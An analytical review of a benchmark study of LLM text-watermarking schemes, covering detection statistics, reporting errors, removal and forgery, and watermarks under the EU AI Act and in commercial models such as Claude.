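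DIP and UB also share a generation strategy, but their scores differ by 89 points. In 2024 Liang and colleagues had concluded from UB's poor results that distribution reweight was no better than distribution shift. DIP's score is four times TGRL's, so that conclusion now seems to apply only to UB. Their more specific explanation, that UB's "hard" changes to the probabilities make mismatches worse, could still be right if DIP's changes are gentle enough. But the two schemes also have different detectors, and finding out which difference matters would require running UB's texts through a more tolerant detector.

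EWD shows how much the detector can matter. The ordinary green-list detector counts every token equally, including those where the model had no real choice and the watermark could have no effect. EWD gives each token a weight w that rises with the model's uncertainty at that point, and computes

z = Σ w(g − γ) / √(γ(1 − γ) Σ w²),

where g and γ mean the same as in the earlier formulas. With equal weights, this is the ordinary z-score.

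Suppose a text of 200 tokens contains 100 where the model had a wide choice, of which 71 are green, and 100 where it had none, of which 25 are green by chance. The ordinary z-score is (96 − 50)/6.1 ≈ 7.5. If the detector gives the forced tokens a weight of zero, the surplus of green tokens is still 46, but the standard deviation falls to 4.3. The z-score for the same text rises to 10.6 because the detector no longer includes noise from tokens that carry no watermark.

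On Qwen text with typos added, EWD raised TGRL's detection rate from 0.222 to 0.472. If the scores are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1, the average z rose from about 1.6 to 2.3. That is a gain of roughly 45%, close to the 41% in the example. However, EWD also needs a language model during detection to estimate how predictable each token was, whereas TGRL's ordinary detector needs only the key.

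It also complicates the study's explanation of failures. EWD does not repair the mismatch that Liang and colleagues blamed for TGRL's losses under word edits, yet it recovers a quarter of all the texts. Much of TGRL's trouble on Qwen must therefore come from a signal too weak to withstand much loss.

SynthID-Text draws several candidate tokens and picks one through a knockout tournament. Keyed random values, seeded by the preceding tokens, decide each round. Its results stayed close to TGRL's, though the two choose tokens quite differently. This is compatible with the idea that context dependency matters most, but GO and DIP also depend on context and did far better under typos. SynthID-Text and TGRL more likely had similar amounts of signal at the settings used.

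### Reporting problems

Liang's group kept several sentences from 2024 after the data changed. The group still describes TGRL as robust to typos and swaps when each is applied alone, which was reasonable for OPT (0.788 and 0.874) but not for Qwen. They also still describe RDF as more vulnerable to translation than to Dipper, although on Qwen it scored 0.978 after translation and 0.738 at DP-40. They did revise their list of schemes vulnerable to word edits, replacing GO, which was listed in December 2024, with UPV in the 2025 versions. They left the general explanation about text-dependent schemes unchanged.

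The study is also inconsistent about SIR's category. The December 2024 summary attributes SIR's trouble with strong paraphrasing to a distribution-reweight strategy, but the study's classification lists SIR under distribution shift. This matters because the study's main claim is about design categories.

It is unclear which Llama model the study used. The 2024 versions name Llama2-7B-chat, while the 2025 text and the reporting checklist that Liang and colleagues filed with the published paper refer to a 7B version of Llama 3. Meta released Llama 3 in 8B and 70B sizes, not 7B. The perplexity (6.15) and the gap between UG's scores on the two datasets (0.28) are the same under both names, so the results are most likely still from Llama 2 and only the label changed. A smaller error is that the related-work appendix still includes a promise to revise that section, apparently left over from a reply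 to reviewers.

The missing sample size for the Qwen tests is a bigger problem. On the checklist, the team said they had reported the number of examples and statistics such as error bars, but the sections they cite don't give the number of texts for Qwen. The first study used 1,000 prompts per scheme. Some Qwen entries look as though they come from far fewer, because 0.222, 0.956 and 0.978 are 10/45, 43/45 and 44/45 to three decimal places. Other entries, such as 0.472 and 0.920, don't fit a denominator of 45, so the sample size may have varied, or the match may be a coincidence.

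If the samples were that small, a detection rate near one half would have a standard error of about 7.5 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for 1,000 texts. GO's lead over TGRL at DP-40 on Qwen (0.560 to 0.485) could then easily be due to chance, and UG's lead over RDF would be doubtful too. The gap between DIP and UB under typos and RDF's improvement after translation are both far too large to be noise.

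## The recommendations, and the evidence on them up to December 2026

The published paper closes with advice for people who run watermarks and people who test them. Liang and colleagues recommend the RDF and UG schemes to withstand paraphrasing and mixing with other text. They warn against UPV and SIR wherever people are likely to try hard to remove the watermark.

The results support the warning. UPV detected only 40% of Qwen's unedited summaries, and SIR failed under every combination of edits. A fault in the code may explain some of SIR's failures, but anyone who deployed the same code would have the same fault. The warning should also cover UB, whose detector identified none of the Qwen texts after word swaps and 3% after typos.

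There is good evidence for using UG against paraphrasing, where it beat TGRL and GO on all three models at DP-40. The evidence for using it against mixing is much weaker. The table shows detection rates when watermarked passages make up three quarters of a text.

| Scheme | OPT-1.3B | Llama | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GO | 0.992 | 0.825 | 0.982 |
| RDF | 0.974 | 0.307 | 0.978 |
| TGRL | 0.836 | 0.348 | 0.833 |
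| UG | 0.534 | 0.190 | 0.991 |

UG comes last on two models and first on the third. Its Qwen results are also odd. The detector caught 85.7% of texts in which one watermarked passage made up a tenth of the text, but only 71.4% of texts with three such passages, although more watermarked text should make detection easier. The sample was probably tiny, because ten of UG's 14 results on edited Qwen text match multiples of 1/42 to three decimal places. If so, the gap between those two figures may be only six texts. GO did well on every model, and an operator worried mainly about mixing would do better to choose it, though Liang's group don't recommend it.

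RDF's resistance to paraphrasing depends heavily on the model, as its score of 0.303 on Llama showed. It also takes a lot of computation, because it runs repeated alignment searches. Liang's group nonetheless call both UG and RDF lightweight and suggest them for services that need to keep costs down, such as online moderation. That description fits UG, whose detector only counts words from one list. UPV's classifier, which they reject as too computationally demanding, may well need less computation per text than RDF.

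Watermarking may also reduce text quality. Liang and colleagues measured quality partly with MAUVE, which compares a collection of watermarked texts with a collection of ordinary ones, and P-SP, which measures similarity of meaning. RDF and GO scored well below TGRL, UG, SIR and UPV, and the team concluded that an operator must give up either quality or robustness. But UG is in the high-quality group and they recommend it for its robustness, so the trade-off can't be that strict. The low scores of RDF and GO are also surprising, because both schemes leave the average probabilities unchanged. Perhaps they make the same choices whenever their random numbers repeat, which would reduce variety across a collection even if each text read well.

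### Forgery

Liang's group tested only watermark removal, not forgery (producing text that the detector wrongly attributes to the watermarked model) or the related problem of working out a green list from samples. Both are weaknesses of UG, because every text it marks carries evidence about the same list, whereas TGRL spreads the evidence over many lists. UG's designers accepted this risk.

A watermark whose list changes with the context can also be forged. The *MarkSec* benchmark (Li, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) tested forgery against TGRL. The detector accepted 98 to 100% of the forged texts, and 47 to 64% also passed an automatic quality check. The forger could query the model and see its token scores, which a provider can withhold.

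Robustness can itself help a forger, even one who knows nothing about the list. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, points out that a third party can add malicious content to a robustly marked text and the provider will still appear to have written it. In the earlier example, UG's mark survived the replacement of half the tokens and TGRL's did not. Whoever replaced those words could have reversed the meaning, and UG's detector would still attribute the result to the model. (A single inserted "not" would get past either detector.)

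Puccetti found no method that meets both demands. Marks that survive editing can be forged, and unforgeable marks, such as digitally signed metadata, are easy to remove. The better choice depends on which failure would do more harm. A school that wants to catch copied essays will worry mostly about removal, while a company that could be blamed for a forged statement has some reason to prefer a mark that is harder to forge, even if it is easier to remove.

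### A second detector

For schemes with unreliable detectors, Liang's group suggest adding a generic detector, a classifier that detects watermarked text without the key. They trained one from RoBERTa, a language model often used for classification. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught between 97.0% (GO) and 99.9% (UG) of unedited watermarked texts. After Dipper rewrote the texts at DP-40, fewer than 7% escaped both this classifier and the scheme's own detector.

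These numbers are hard to interpret because OPT-1.3B wrote all the watermarked examples and ChatGPT wrote all the unwatermarked ones. A classifier could score well by learning to tell a small model's prose from ChatGPT's, without detecting the watermark.

The paraphrasing result makes this more likely. UB's own detector caught only 14.9% of texts at DP-40. If the two detectors together caught at least 93%, the classifier must have caught about 78% of the texts on its own. For UPV the figure is about 87%. UB's detector is fragile enough to miss a signal that is still there, but the classifier could just as easily have picked up traces of OPT's or Dipper's style. Running the classifier on unwatermarked text from OPT-1.3B would largely settle the question. If it flagged that text too, it would be an ordinary detector of machine-generated text, which Liang's group expect to become less effective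 as models improve.

Liang and colleagues also say that using a generic detector alongside the watermark's own detector can catch more watermarked text without much loss of precision. Suppose an operator flags a text whenever either detector responds, and each wrongly flags 1% of honest texts. The combined rate is between 1% and 2%, and is 1.99% if the errors are independent. The teacher with 300 honest essays should expect up to six false alarms instead of three. Setting each detector to 0.5% would keep the total within 1%, but the detectors would miss more watermarked texts. An attacker can also train a generic detector and use it to judge whether an edit is likely to work.

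### How to test a watermark

The advice for researchers is mostly sound, and the study's own results support it. Liang and colleagues recommend testing on several models and tasks, reporting detection rates at a fixed low false positive rate, and applying alterations both in combination and at a range of strengths. They also recommend several measures of text quality, with human judges where feasible. At DP-40, RDF ranked first of six schemes on OPT but fifth on Llama, which a test on one model would have missed. Testing one edit at a time would also have missed GO's collapse under typos combined with swaps.

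The recommendations omit three steps that would have prevented problems in the study itself. The first is matching schemes for strength or text quality before comparing them, even though WaterPark concedes that better settings might reveal more of each method's potential. The second is using edited human text as a control, which would have shown whether UPV's detector was responding to Dipper. The third is reporting the number of texts behind each rate.

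Liang's group report removal and text quality separately, which is another weakness. Suppose a rewrite removes the watermark from 80% of texts, and 60% of the rewritten texts are still good. Between 40% and 60% of the texts could then be both unmarked and good, depending on the overlap. In *MarkSec*, Li and colleagues count a removal only if the same text also passes an automatic quality check. Under this rule, the method that removed the most watermarks from C4 web text was no longer the best. Removal rates alone can therefore make a watermark look weaker than it is.

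Liang and colleagues also wrote their checklist with an adversary in mind, but most people who edit machine-written text are probably just trying to improve it. *EntroBench* reports that such edits can weaken a watermark too, so a missing watermark is poor evidence that anyone tried to remove it.

### Rewriting by capable models

Liang's group also had ChatGPT rewrite 100 texts per scheme, all of which the scheme's detector had flagged. One rewrite brought every scheme's detection rate below 30%, and a few more rounds brought even UG and GO below 15%. With samples of 100, sampling error could shift a rate near 30% by about nine percentage points either way, which is small compared with the drop from 100%.

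They treat this result as probably outside their threat model, since anyone with a model that good could have it write the text directly. They advise other researchers to concentrate on alterations that require few resources.

That is a fair point about someone who has the better model. But rewording a text is easier than working out what it should say, so the rewriter doesn't have to be better than the writer. Someone could have a weaker model reword a leading model's answer to a hard question. Liang's threat model includes this case, because it allows the adversary any language model less capable than the original. Liang's ChatGPT test doesn't cover it, since ChatGPT was probably stronger than the models whose text it rewrote.

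Suitable rewriters are also easy to find. Puccetti notes that several open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, perform comparably to closed ones. If an open model is good enough to write the whole text, Liang's argument amounts to an admission that watermarks on other models can't be used to catch someone using the open one.

Li and colleagues' results suggest that future tests should include capable rewriters. They found that general rewriting by a language model did best on C4 when they also counted text quality, at all three levels of strictness they tried for the quality check.

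*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada et al., 2025) tested a theoretical argument that any watermark can be removed without spoiling the text. Automated removal succeeded only 26% of the time, or 10% after human quality review. This is compatible with the result for general rewriting, because the study tested a long series of small changes. A watermark can survive those and still be removed by general rewriting, which replaces the whole text at once.

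The drop from 26% to 10% is still a reason for caution about *MarkSec*. Li and colleagues rely on an automatic judge, and the true success rates would be lower if people rejected some of the rewrites it accepts. People are probably less likely to reject a fluent paraphrase by a good language model than a text altered by a long series of small edits, so the correction may be smaller for general rewriting.

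### Watermarks in use

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. Systems already on the market had until December 2. The marking methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. The European Commission (2026) defines robustness in its guidelines as covering both common alterations and adversarial attacks, though providers needn't adopt methods that are still experimental.

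Providers can demonstrate compliance by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Commission says about 190 organizations had signed it by the end of July, and Information Age reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic have agreed to the rules.

The code has looser requirements for plain text than for other content. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that signatories must watermark plain text of more than 200 tokens even if detection is less reliable, and may restrict the detector to verified experts such as researchers, journalists and authorities. Shorter texts need no mark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only one layer of marking, and the code's robustness measure doesn't apply to systems that need only one layer. That measure therefore seems not to cover the kind of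 text that Liang's group studied, although the Act's own requirement still applies.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (August 2026) describes its watermark as a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind has tested on live Gemini traffic. Anthropic says light editing probably won't remove the mark completely, but replacing every word will.

Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* adds that the mark may be undetectable in very short passages and after heavy editing, paraphrase, translation or mixing with other writing. On six older Claude models, it may also be unreliable if a developer changes the default sampling settings. These alterations to the text are much the same as those that weakened most schemes in WaterPark, but Anthropic doesn't give detection rates for them.

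Of the schemes that Liang's group tested, SynthID-Text is thus the closest to the watermarks in commercial use. It did about as well as TGRL in their tests, and Dipper at DP-40 removed the mark from about half the texts. But they tested SynthID-Text on Qwen with one group of settings, and Anthropic uses its own version on different models, so those rates may not apply to Claude.

Neither Google nor Anthropic chose a scheme that Liang's group recommends. Anthropic stresses that its watermark gives Claude no standing preference for particular words, because the choice between two synonyms changes with the words before them. UG, by contrast, always favors the same half of the vocabulary. Google DeepMind compared users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini answers and found no significant difference. A company with paying customers has a reason to put text quality ahead of resistance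 to paraphrasing.

Widespread watermarking also limits what rewriting text with a capable model can achieve. Anthropic says that a translation by Claude carries Claude's watermark because Claude chooses every word, and the same should be true of a full paraphrase. A rewrite by a watermarked model may erase the first provider's watermark, but it adds the second provider's, so the text is still detectable as machine-written, whereas an open-weight model running without a watermark adds no new one.

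Anyone who wants to know whether a text is machine-written will then have to check for many marks, because each provider has its own key. Puccetti suggests a central service that would pass a text to every participating provider's detector, and the code sets a deadline of February 2, 2027 for making detection interoperable. Such a service would need much stricter thresholds than WaterPark's. If ten detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of human-written texts, and their errors were independent, 9.6% of those texts would be flagged by at least one detector, or about 29 of the teacher's 300 essays. To keep the total near 1%, each detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%, which raises the z-score threshold from 2.33 to 3.09. Most unedited watermarked texts of reasonable length would still score well above that. But if editing had reduced the average score to 2.3, the detector would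 catch only about a fifth of the watermarked texts, compared with half at WaterPark's threshold.
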